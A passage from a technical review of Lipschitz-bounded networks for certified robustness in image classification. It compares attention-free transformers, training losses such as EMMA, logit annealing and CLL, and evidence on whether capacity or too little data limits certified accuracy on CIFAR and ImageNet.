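| LiResNet, for comparison | – | 66.9 | 38.3 |

The best of these transformers contains no attention. Removing attention raised CRA on CIFAR-100 by 5.3 points, and replacing the conventional residual connection added another 2.8. The comparison with LiResNet is slightly unfair to the transformers, because the paper labels the LiResNet in this table as having 256 channels, but its scores match those of the 512-channel network elsewhere in the paper. At 256 channels, LiResNet has a CRA of 37.8% on CIFAR-100, 1.3 points above the best transformer.

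Hu, Zou and colleagues blame loose bounds for the low scores of Lipschitz attention. The results of CertViT, a 2023 method that certifies pretrained transformers with L2 attention, fit this explanation, because its networks classify about as many images correctly as other Lipschitz-bounded networks but very few of those images can be certified. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists CertViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 46.2%, close to the largest SLL network's, but its CRA is 9.1%, against 36.5% for SLL. On Tiny-ImageNet, CertViT classifies 36.3% of the images correctly and certifies 2.3%.

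LipShiFT keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with a fixed shift, which moves some channels to neighbouring positions in the image. A shift only rearranges values, so it cannot increase distances. Menon and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward part with LiResNet's linear residual convolution. With 49 million parameters, LipShiFT has a CRA of 34.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.8% with generated data. This is far better than CertViT but below a LiResNet with 5 million parameters, which reaches 36.3% without generated data.

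Even LipShiFT's figures may be too high. The network uses dropout, which switches off a random share of its values during training. When certifying, Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by the share that dropout keeps. But in PyTorch, which they used, dropout does nothing after training, so it doesn't make the finished network any less sensitive. The reduced bound can therefore be lower than the true Lipschitz constant, which would make some certificates false. In their experiments, the highest dropout rate, 60%, gave the worst clean accuracy and the best certified accuracy, and they attribute the better certified accuracy to this scaling.

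A small Lipschitz bound can also make language models with attention much less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers on text with averaged skip connections, no layer normalisation and a limit on the norm of every weight matrix. They also rescaled the attention scores so that attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs stay small. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. They could match the baseline only by relaxing the weight limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

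That number is a poor measure of the model's actual sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480, so the model was operating far from the worst case the bound allows. The experiment also uses a different distance measure from image certification and certifies no predictions. On the much easier task of modeling Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 had a lower validation loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

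Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Like LipShiFT, LipNeXt borrows from the layout of modern transformers but uses shifts instead of attention.

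## How much accuracy is lost to the training loss?

The architectures compared so far mostly differ by a few points of CRA. Changing only the loss, the quantity that training minimises, can matter far more. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained one Lipschitz-bounded design on CIFAR-10 with different values of one number in the loss. Clean accuracy ranged from 63% to 89%, and CRA from 62% to below 1%.

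### Temperature and offset

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes, this loss equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. A larger margin always lowers the loss, but it never reaches zero.

An ordinary network can enlarge all its margins by multiplying its scores by a constant. But once a 1-Lipschitz network's scores change as fast as the constraint allows, it can increase an image's margin only by moving the decision boundary away from that image, which may bring the boundary closer to other images or put them on the wrong side.

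Suppose training on ten images can produce either of two 1-Lipschitz networks. Network A classifies all ten correctly, each with a margin of 0.1. Network B classifies nine correctly with a margin of 0.5 and the tenth wrongly with a margin of −0.5. Certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, so A has a clean accuracy of 100% and a CRA of zero, while B has 90% for both. Brau and colleagues call a network like A "certifiable but useless" because its certificates are valid but cover only tiny radii.

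Losses for Lipschitz-bounded networks often include a temperature T, which divides the scores, and an offset ξ, which is subtracted from the correct score during training. With two classes, the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−(m − ξ)/T)).

These two settings decide which network has the lower average loss.

| Temperature T | Offset ξ | Loss of network A | Loss of network B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
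| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.52 | B |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 4.02 | 1.62 | B |

At T = 1, the loss is almost linear over such small margins, so it depends mainly on the average margin. B has the lower loss because its average margin is four times A's. A low temperature makes the loss steep for wrong answers and nearly flat for right ones, which favours A. The offset shifts the steep part so that an image counts as right only if its margin exceeds 0.3.

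Without the Lipschitz constraint, training would favour A even at T = 1. Multiplying A's scores by 100 gives every image a margin of 10 and a loss below 0.0001. No rescaling can bring B's loss below 0.33, because a larger scale also increases the loss from its one mistake.

Béthune and colleagues show that at high temperature T, two-class cross-entropy approaches log 2 − m/(2T), where m is the margin. Training then maximises the average margin, even if this lowers accuracy.

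Dividing the scores by T has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/T. Chiron and colleagues used this equivalence in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where they varied the constant L and used no offset.

| Lipschitz constant L | Equivalent temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5 | 47.2 |
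| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6 | 0.8 |

A temperature of 1, the default in ordinary training, is a poor choice even for certification. Lowering it to 0.25 adds 15 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of CRA. Below that, clean accuracy keeps rising towards the 93.0% of an ordinary ResNet-18, but the certificates disappear. The temperature matters only during training, because rescaling a finished network's scores doesn't change its certified radii.

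Chiron and colleagues also tried setting L automatically, adjusting it after each pass through the data until the network's predicted probabilities matched how often it was right. On CIFAR-100 without an offset, L settled at about 25, which gave a clean accuracy of 57.3% and a CRA of only 10.4%. The value of L that makes the probabilities reliable is therefore far from the value that gives the most certificates. On CIFAR-10, adding an offset of 3 to the same procedure gave a CRA of 63.1%, slightly above the best result in the table.

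### GloRo's single rival

If the network predicts class j, the score of GloRo's extra "not robust" class is

f_⊥(x) = the largest value of f_i(x) + ε · K_ji over all other classes i,

where K_ji is the Lipschitz bound on the difference between scores j and i. The term ε · K_ji is the most that a perturbation of size ε could help class i to catch up. The prediction is certified when f_j is at least as large as f_⊥.

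The loss puts little pressure on a class that is almost as close as the strongest rival, because f_⊥ depends only on the strongest rival and the other classes enter the softmax without the added term. After training has pushed the strongest rival down, another class can take its place, which Hu, Zou and colleagues compare to a game of "whack-a-mole".

During the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival class differed from that of the previous epoch for more than 30% of training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, it differed for about 10%. The closest rival class therefore changed more often on the dataset with more classes, but the measurement doesn't show how much accuracy is lost as a result.

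### EMMA

Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), the loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues proposed instead, adds a term to every rival at once. For an image of class y, it is

loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε̃_i · K_yi) ),

where the sum includes the correct class, for which the added term is zero. The radius ε̃_i adapts to each rival:

ε̃_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε.

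Before the limits apply, this is the radius within which the image is currently certified against class i. Suppose the correct score is 1.0, ε is 36/255 and every K_yi is √2, so that the full added term is 0.2. A rival with a score of 1.1 is ahead of the correct class, so EMMA adds nothing and the loss works like ordinary cross-entropy. A rival at 0.9 trails by less than 0.2, so EMMA raises it to 1.0, a tie with the correct class. A rival at 0.5 trails by more than 0.2, so EMMA adds the full term and raises it to 0.7. Training therefore concentrates on correct answers first, and the required margin widens as the network becomes able to provide it.

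The program has to treat ε̃_i as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise, the rival's score would cancel out in a tie, and training would not lower it.

The target radius ε also changes during training. It rises steadily from 3.6/255 to 72/255 over the first half, then stays at 72/255, which is twice the radius used for the main results (36/255).

Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo TRADES, a version of the older loss that balances accuracy against robustness. Both networks in the table have 12 blocks and 256 channels.

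| Dataset | Network | Clean, TRADES (%) | Clean, EMMA (%) | CRA, TRADES (%) | CRA, EMMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
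| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

For LiResNet, EMMA's gain in CRA grows with the number of classes, from 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, as we would expect if the gain comes from handling rival classes that change during training. For the convolutional network, the gain is slightly larger on CIFAR-100 than on Tiny-ImageNet. On both of these harder datasets, EMMA also lowers clean accuracy by two to four points. Some of its gain may therefore come from a different balance between accuracy and margin, which the older loss might also have reached with a different setting.

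The adaptive radius appears to be important. Hu, Zou and colleagues ran into underfitting with the stricter loss, which had a fixed margin. It added the full ε · K_yi to every rival from the start, which restricted the Lipschitz constant more strongly. Their remedies for the underfitting could lead to robust overfitting, meaning high CRA on the training images but much lower CRA on test images. The fixed margin also left a larger gap between clean accuracy and CRA, and performed worse overall. Underfitting in a Lipschitz-bounded network may therefore come from the loss as well as the network's size.

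### Does limited capacity prevent large margins?

A 2022 version of SOC used certificate regularization (CR), which subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss of every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that CR keeps rewarding a larger margin no matter how large it already is. Its gradient also jumps when an image becomes correctly classified, and grows without limit as the correct class's probability approaches 1, so a few easy images can dominate training.

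They argue that Lipschitz-bounded networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their proof uses a ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for an image with a margin of at least τ, and falls in a straight line in between. It also uses the Rademacher complexity ℜ, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random signs. Each of the n training images gets a random +1 or −1, and ℜ is the average agreement between these signs and the losses of the best-matching network. With probability at least 1 − δ,

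average training loss ≥ P − 2ℜ − 3 · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where P is the error rate on new images. For networks with Lipschitz constant L, they also show that

ℜ ≤ (L/τ) · (average length of the training images as vectors).

If a small L makes ℜ small, the training loss can't be much lower than the error rate on new images, which means many training images must fall short of the margin τ.

The bound is far too loose to establish this for real images. CIFAR images have a typical length of about 14 after the average image is subtracted, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the formula gives an upper bound of 70 on ℜ. But ℜ can't exceed about 0.5 anyway for a loss between 0 and 1. The theorem also takes the error rate P as given, so it can't explain why that rate is high.

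The random-label experiment by Béthune and colleagues tests this more directly. Because 91% of the training images were certified at 36/255, the ramp loss at τ = 0.2 was at most about 0.09, while the error rate on new images was 99%. From these numbers, the theorem gives an ℜ of at least about 0.44, close to the maximum, so limited complexity was not an obstacle at this margin. It may still be one at much larger margins, which would be consistent with the ceiling of 2.0 that Lai and colleagues observed.

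### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues' remedy is to stop rewarding images that already have a large margin. Their logit annealing loss is

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the correct class's probability after applying the temperature and offset. They set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p)^β, adapted from an earlier method called focal loss, shrinks as p grows. With one serious rival, the factor is about 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. The reward therefore fades over roughly the range of margins that these networks can reach.

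| Network | Dataset | Clean, without → with annealing loss (%) | CRA at 36/255, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-100 | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 |
| BRONet | Tiny-ImageNet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 |
| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers | ImageNet | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 |

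Unlike EMMA, this loss raises clean accuracy on every dataset, so it does more than trade between clean and certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it accounts for more than half of BRONet's lead over LiResNet. The loss added 1.3 points to LiResNet's CRA of 35.3%, while a different pooling layer and the BRO layers added 0.5 each. On CIFAR-100, the loss left BRONet-L's CRA unchanged at 36/255 but raised it by 1.1 points at 108/255.

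In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with CR added and 0.284 with logit annealing. CR also spread the radii more widely, which supports the claim that it favours images with large margins.

The evidence for annealing itself is weaker. On a smaller CIFAR-100 network, Lai and colleagues tried β = 1, 3, 5 and 7, and CRA at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%. At 108/255, it fell from 17.2% to 16.1% as β increased, as expected if annealing gives up the largest margins. They did not try β = 0, which would remove the annealing but keep the temperature and offset, so much of the gain could come from those two settings.

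### The calibrated loss with slack control

Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, identified the same problem of scale in networks whose Lipschitz constant K can vary. When training reduces K, the differences between scores shrink too, but cross-entropy still requires differences of the original size for a low loss. Images can then remain too close to the decision boundary, while the pressure to reduce K makes the function smoother than necessary.

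Their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) divides the score by K. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1 and a single score f(x), it applies the logistic function to

(f(x)/K − y · ε) / σ, where σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p).

Since f/K is 1-Lipschitz, σ acts as the temperature and ε as the offset. The slack p controls how lightly the loss penalizes images on the wrong side of the margin. More slack raises the temperature and makes the classifier smoother. For ε = 0.5, increasing p from 0.01 to 0.1 increases σ from 0.11 to 0.23.

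Losch and colleagues first tested CLL on two interlocking crescents of points, where they knew the exact distance between the classes. With the largest margin the data allowed, a seven-layer network trained with CLL certified every point, but the same network trained with GloRo did not. When they set the margin too large, GloRo's decision boundary eventually became almost a straight line.

On Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced the loss of existing networks and also compared a small convolutional network with much larger ones.

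| Network on Tiny-ImageNet | Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) | CRA at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 4.3M parameters | GloRo (re-run) | 39.5 | 23.9 | 9.0 |
| Small convolutional, 4.3M parameters | CLL, ε = 0.5, p = 0.01 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 10.7 |
| SOC, 20 layers | Original | 31.7 | 21.0 | 7.5 |
| SOC, 20 layers | CLL | 32.6 | 26.0 | 15.5 |
| SLL X-Large, 1.1B parameters | AOL loss | 32.1 | 23.2 | 12.0 |
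| Sandwich, 39M parameters | AOL loss | 33.4 | 24.7 | 13.4 |
| Small convolutional, 4.3M parameters | CLL, ε = 1, p = 0.025 | 33.5 | 25.3 | 13.8 |

The new loss added 5 points of CRA to the SOC network and doubled its CRA at the largest radius, without lowering clean accuracy. With more slack and a larger training margin, the small convolutional network slightly outperformed an SLL network with about 250 times as many parameters. The loss also affects how tight the Lipschitz bound is. For the small network, the largest slope Losch and colleagues could find rose from 53% of the bound with GloRo to 64% with CLL at the first setting.

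Some of the published differences between layers come from the losses used to train them. On CIFAR-100, the original CPL network had a CRA of 33.4%, about three points below SLL. Trained with CLL, it reached 36.3% with the same clean accuracy, and its CRA at 108/255 rose from 12.6% to 21.5%. SLL gained almost nothing from CLL because it already used the AOL loss, which has a temperature and an offset.

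At a radius of 36/255, replacing a poorly scaled loss has added about three to five points of CRA in several networks. Refining a loss that already suited the network has usually added two points or less. So a better loss of this kind is unlikely to close a gap of tens of points.

### One architecture, two losses

All of these losses try to balance accuracy and margin. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested how accurate a 1-Lipschitz network becomes when the loss stops asking for a margin. They designed one architecture for CIFAR-10 and trained it with a loss that has an adjustable number t:

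loss = cross-entropy of softmax( s / (std(s) + t) − y ).

Here s is the list of scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With t = 0, the loss divides the scores by their standard deviation, so their absolute size doesn't matter. Scores with a standard deviation of 0.001 give the same loss as they would if scaled up to a standard deviation of 1. With t = 0.1, the division leaves those scores about a hundredth as large as it would with t = 0, and the network has to spread them further apart to lower the loss.

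| Value of t | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

The division by std(s) happens only in the loss, so both networks are 1-Lipschitz. Prach and Lampert found that initialisation and batch normalisation caused most of the difficulty in making one architecture work for both goals. Lipschitz-bounded networks usually train best when each layer starts close to the identity, while high clean accuracy requires random starting weights. They initialised the layers with random orthogonal matrices and replaced batch normalisation with the division by std(s).

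The norm-bounded network's clean accuracy of 93.2% is close to the ordinary convolutional network's 94%. Its weights came directly from training, whereas the norm-bounded twin of an ordinary network is made by rescaling the weights after training. Norm-bounded layers and the absence of max pooling therefore can't explain why certified networks misclassify so many CIFAR-10 images. The experiment doesn't establish the same for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

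It also doesn't show that one network can be both accurate and robust. The two results come from different weights, and no value of t that Prach and Lampert tried did well on both measures. Training with another loss might produce a network that does, but the architecture may be too small to be both accurate and robust, or 50,000 images may be too few to learn from. Prach and Lampert think the main obstacle is the amount of training data.

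## Is the problem too little capacity or too little data?

Hu, Leino and colleagues disagree with Prach and Lampert about the main obstacle, and blame limited capacity, which makes a network underfit. Results on the training images should differ depending on whether a network lacks capacity or data. A network with too little capacity leaves many of its training images misclassified or uncertified however long it trains, whereas one with too little data certifies nearly all of them but does much worse on new images.

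### A near-perfect fit to CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested this on CIFAR-10 with two 1-Lipschitz networks, a convolutional network with CPL layers and an MLP with AOL layers. They trained both for 3,000 epochs without augmentation and set the loss offset to √2, the margin that certifies an image at a radius of 1, seven times the usual ε.

Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the MLP certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1. CRA was far lower on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck".

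The result contradicts the general claim that Lipschitz-bounded networks cannot fit CIFAR-10. It is consistent with the ceiling of 2.0 that Lai and colleagues found on training margins, because a radius of 1 requires a margin of only 1.41.

This result doesn't strictly refute the statement by Hu, Leino and colleagues, which was about LiResNet, because nobody has published a LiResNet run under the same conditions. But for the statement to hold in general, LiResNet would have to be much worse at memorising than a plain stack of dense layers.

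### Why similar networks seem to underfit

Augmentation, training length and the loss all affect how much of the training set a network can fit.

Augmentation effectively enlarges the training set. Prach and Lampert's usual recipe crops each image at random, sometimes mirrors it and blanks out a random patch. If the crop can shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, as is common, there are 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image before any blanking, or about 8 million for all of CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they reduced the images to their 16 strongest patterns of variation. A 1-Lipschitz network then certified 64% of the training images with augmentation and 97% without it.

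On complete images, augmentation mattered much less. With augmentation, the same kind of network certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images at ε = 36/255, so the near-perfect fit at the usual radius doesn't depend on removing augmentation.

Training length is a more likely reason for the disagreement. Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take many epochs, and they usually trained for 3,000. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) lists LiResNet's default as 800. A network stopped after 800 epochs may still be far from its best fit, and its training log would look as if the network lacked capacity.

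The loss has a similar effect. Béthune and colleagues trained the same small 1-Lipschitz architecture on subsets ranging from 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with several values of τ, which multiplies the scores in the loss and is the inverse of the temperature T. When τ was small, training and validation accuracy stayed close together but levelled off early, which is underfitting. When τ was large, training accuracy rose well above validation accuracy, and closing the gap took more images. Whether this architecture underfitted therefore depended on the loss.

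Hu, Leino and colleagues capped the training radius in the EMMA loss at 108/255. An offset of √2 keeps pushing every image towards a margin more than twice as large as that cap requires. This may help a network memorise its training set, although Prach and Lampert didn't test the offset separately.

Another difference is that Hu, Leino and colleagues trained most of their networks on generated images as well as the original ones. A network that can memorise 50,000 images may underfit a million, so both diagnoses could be correct for the data each group used. Prach and Lampert say that their own networks have enough capacity for the present amount of data, but they expect larger models to help once there are many times more images.

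Memorising a training set is also weak evidence of how much capacity a network needs to classify new images robustly. The fitting experiment shows that certifying the training images doesn't take more capacity, but a classifier that is robust on new images may be more complicated than one that fits 50,000 points.

### Has anyone fitted CIFAR-100 or ImageNet?

Prach and Lampert report their fitting experiment only for CIFAR-10. The nearest equivalent for CIFAR-100 is the random-label experiment by Béthune and colleagues, whose network certified 91% of its training images at 36/255 after only 250 epochs.

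Random labels should be harder to fit than the true ones, because random labeling usually gives similar images different labels. So a Lipschitz-bounded network can very probably fit the real CIFAR-100 labels at this radius. But at a radius of 72/255 the certified share fell to 19%, so the experiment doesn't show a CIFAR-100 fit comparable to the MLP's at a radius of 1.

For ImageNet, there seems to be no such result at any radius. Even Hu, Hu and Fredrikson give no CRA on training images for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The evidence against underfitting is strong on CIFAR-10, indirect on CIFAR-100 and missing on ImageNet.

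### What more images add

If data is the obstacle, CRA on test images should rise steadily with the number of training images. Prach and Lampert tested this by training on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation.

Each doubling of the number of images raised CRA by about 5 points over the range tested, so CRA grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images.

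The results on the other datasets fall on different parts of one S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, CRA was almost flat with very few training images, because any classifier can match chance by always giving the same answer, and then it began to climb. On MNIST, CRA flattened again as it approached 100%. CIFAR-10 lies on the steep middle part.

More computation alone helped much less. With the number of images fixed, longer training improved CRA at first, but each doubling of the epochs added less than the one before. Architecture also mattered little. After long training, the MLP and the convolutional network had very similar CRA, although convolutions are far better than dense layers in ordinary image classification.

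If the trend continued, raising CRA on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 80% would take 3.6 doublings of the training set, to about 600,000 images. Reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million. These figures are probably too low because the curve has to flatten eventually.

Prach and Lampert suggest two reasons for the logarithm. The first applies if the prediction for a test image depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The chance that the nth training image is closer to the test image than all the earlier ones is proportional to 1/n. Adding up 1/n over the training set gives approximately the logarithm of its size, so each doubling of the set improves the neighbours of a typical test image about equally often.

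Prach and Lampert's other explanation is based on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. If images fill a space with d* effective dimensions, this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training images. They estimated d* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the training set reduces the distance by only 2.4%. Reducing it to about 1 would take some 10³¹ images. A good classifier doesn't have to rely on nearest neighbours, but these estimates show that collecting more images helps little if the network cannot generalise in some better way.

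### An easy problem that is hard to solve robustly

Ordinary networks learn CIFAR-10 well from the same 50,000 images, so anyone who attributes the problem to too little data must explain why robustness requires more. Prach and Lampert prove that the difference in the number of images needed can grow exponentially with the number of input values.

The proof constructs a family of two-class problems. Each input consists of d numbers. The first d − 1 are each randomly 1 or −1, so together they specify a corner of a hypercube. A rule φ assigns each corner to a class. The last number is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny.

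An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the sign of the last number always gives the class. A perturbation of size δ can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and use the corner.

One such classifier rounds the first d − 1 numbers to 1 or −1 and looks up the class in φ, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer. A 1-Lipschitz function can also certify every corner at a radius of almost 1, because different corners are at least 2 apart.

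Because φ can be any rule, the class of one corner gives no information about the class of another, and the learner can only guess at corners it hasn't seen. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses d = 23, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, which is barely better than chance. Each additional input dimension doubles the number of examples needed.

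Prach and Lampert also prove a converse, measuring distance by the largest change in any single input value. If the inputs are bounded and some robust classifier exists, a number of examples exponential in d is enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy.

The theorem proves that, in the worst case, robust learning can require vastly more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. It does not prove that this happens for images. Photographs are far more regular than a random φ, since a picture of a horse shifted by one pixel is still a picture of a horse.

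A guarantee from Béthune and colleagues has the same limitation. They prove that, as the training set grows, the training loss of the best Lipschitz-bounded classifier approaches its loss on new images. They also bound the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, for 1-Lipschitz functions that must exceed a fixed margin. This bound doesn't depend on network size, so they infer that networks can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting.

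But the bound grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For CIFAR images and a margin of 36/255, even its lower end has about 6,000 digits, so it guarantees nothing for a training set of 50,000 images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson saw CRA fall when they enlarged their network without adding data.

### Fine detail in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert then looked in real images for a signal like the last number in their construction, one that predicts the class but is too weak for a robust classifier to use.

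Prach and Lampert removed some of the principal components from every CIFAR image, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left. Principal components are directions in the space of images, sorted by how much the dataset varies along them. A CIFAR image has 3,072 of them, as many as it has pixel values. The first few components of a photograph mostly describe broad areas of light and colour, and the later ones describe fine detail.

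| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Ordinary network, test accuracy (%) | 1-Lipschitz network, training CRA (%) | 1-Lipschitz network, test CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet the ordinary network classified 85% of the test images from them. The 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9% even on its training images, below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label.

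The combination of the 16 strongest components with the weak ones is closest to the hypercube. The strong components let the 1-Lipschitz network certify 65% of the training images, but they generalise poorly. The weak components generalise well but hardly help this network, whereas the ordinary network uses them and reaches 86%.

Robust classifiers therefore appear to lose much of the evidence that makes CIFAR-10 easy for ordinary networks. They have to learn from the remaining features, which may take more examples. However, the loss is small when the middle components are available. On components 1 to 512, the ordinary network reaches 91% and the 1-Lipschitz network has a CRA of 61%, almost the same as on complete images. The strong and middle components thus also contain most of the information needed for ordinary accuracy, but the 1-Lipschitz network still does much worse on them.

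In interpreting the 9%, Prach and Lampert also slightly overstate their case when they say that directions with so little variance cannot be used for robust classification. A typical CIFAR image lies a distance of about 14 from the average image, so 2% of the variance corresponds to a distance of about 2. Two images reduced to these components would typically be nearly 3 apart, ten times the 0.282 that certification at 36/255 requires. So a 1-Lipschitz function that certifies most of these training images probably exists, and the network underfit this artificial dataset by failing to learn it.

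The argument is stronger for the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance. Two images reduced to these components are typically about 0.28 apart, right at the limit. An ordinary network still classified 39% of the test images correctly from these components alone.

### What generated images did

Collecting hundreds of thousands of new CIFAR-style photographs would be laborious, so researchers have used diffusion models to generate images instead. They train the model on the dataset's own training images, then generate new images for each class and use the requested class as the label.

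| Network | CIFAR-10 CRA, without → with generated data (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LOT, 40 layers | 64.4 → 69.1 | 32.9 → 36.6 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks, 256 channels | 65.2 → 68.1 | 36.4 → 38.9 |
| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers | 69.2 → 78.1 | 39.0 → 50.1 |

The first two rows come from Altstidl and colleagues, and the third comes from Hu, Leino and colleagues. The network in the third row gained 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Repairing a badly scaled loss is the only change of layer or loss that has had as large an effect in these networks at 36/255.

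Hu, Leino and colleagues also varied the mixture of real and generated images in each training batch.

| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 CRA (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Training only on generated images gave much better results than training only on the real ones. Altstidl and colleagues found the same with two other kinds of network.

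A filtering step complicates the figures of Hu, Leino and colleagues. They scored each generated image with their ResNeXt-101 classifier and discarded the 20% whose labels looked least plausible. The classifier had been pretrained on 940 million photographs, so the filter brought some knowledge from outside CIFAR into the training set. The effect seems to have been small. At a ratio of 1:1, filtering added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where the diffusion model produced more images that didn't match their labels. Altstidl and colleagues used no filter and still got clear gains.

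Generated images help less than real ones. Prach and Lampert report that Hu, Leino and colleagues generated one million images for CIFAR-10, which makes the training set 21 times as large, or 4.4 doublings. The gain of 8.9 points is therefore about 2 points per doubling, compared with 5 for real photographs. The flattening of the curve may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 images and can only produce variations on their content.

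Prach and Lampert also trained on sets of different sizes drawn from a million generated images. CRA kept rising as the set grew, but the gains eventually faded for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. Their CRA estimate for randomized smoothing kept improving.

Altstidl and colleagues found little difference between training on 1, 5 and 10 million generated images, but training longer on them helped. Tripling the epochs from 200 to 600 raised the largest LOT network's CRA from 67.5% to 69.1% with 5 million generated images, but left it at about 64.5% with the original images alone.

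Extra capacity also helped more with generated data. At the longest training time, going from the smallest LiResNet to the largest added 1.1 points without generated data and 1.8 with it. This matches the earlier finding that dense layers help mainly when there are generated images to train them on. These results suggest that a shortage of data limits performance more than capacity does when networks train only on the original set, and that capacity and training time become limits once there are enough images.

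More generated data alone will probably not close the remaining gap. Brau and colleagues cite Bartoldson and colleagues, who used adversarial training on 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images to reach 74% accuracy under attack, without certificates. Their scaling law predicts a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times more than the 10²¹ they used. They defended against a different kind of perturbation, so their estimate doesn't transfer directly to Lipschitz-bounded networks.

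### Are generated images just easier?

Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute the benefit of generated data to the network's limited capacity. They observed that training accuracy rises faster on generated images and concluded that these images are easier to classify on average. In their view, a Lipschitz-bounded network uses much of its capacity to memorize hard photographs, such as outliers and images close to the boundary between two classes, and this does little for robustness. When generated images make up most of each batch, hard images become rarer, and the network can use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary for the rest.

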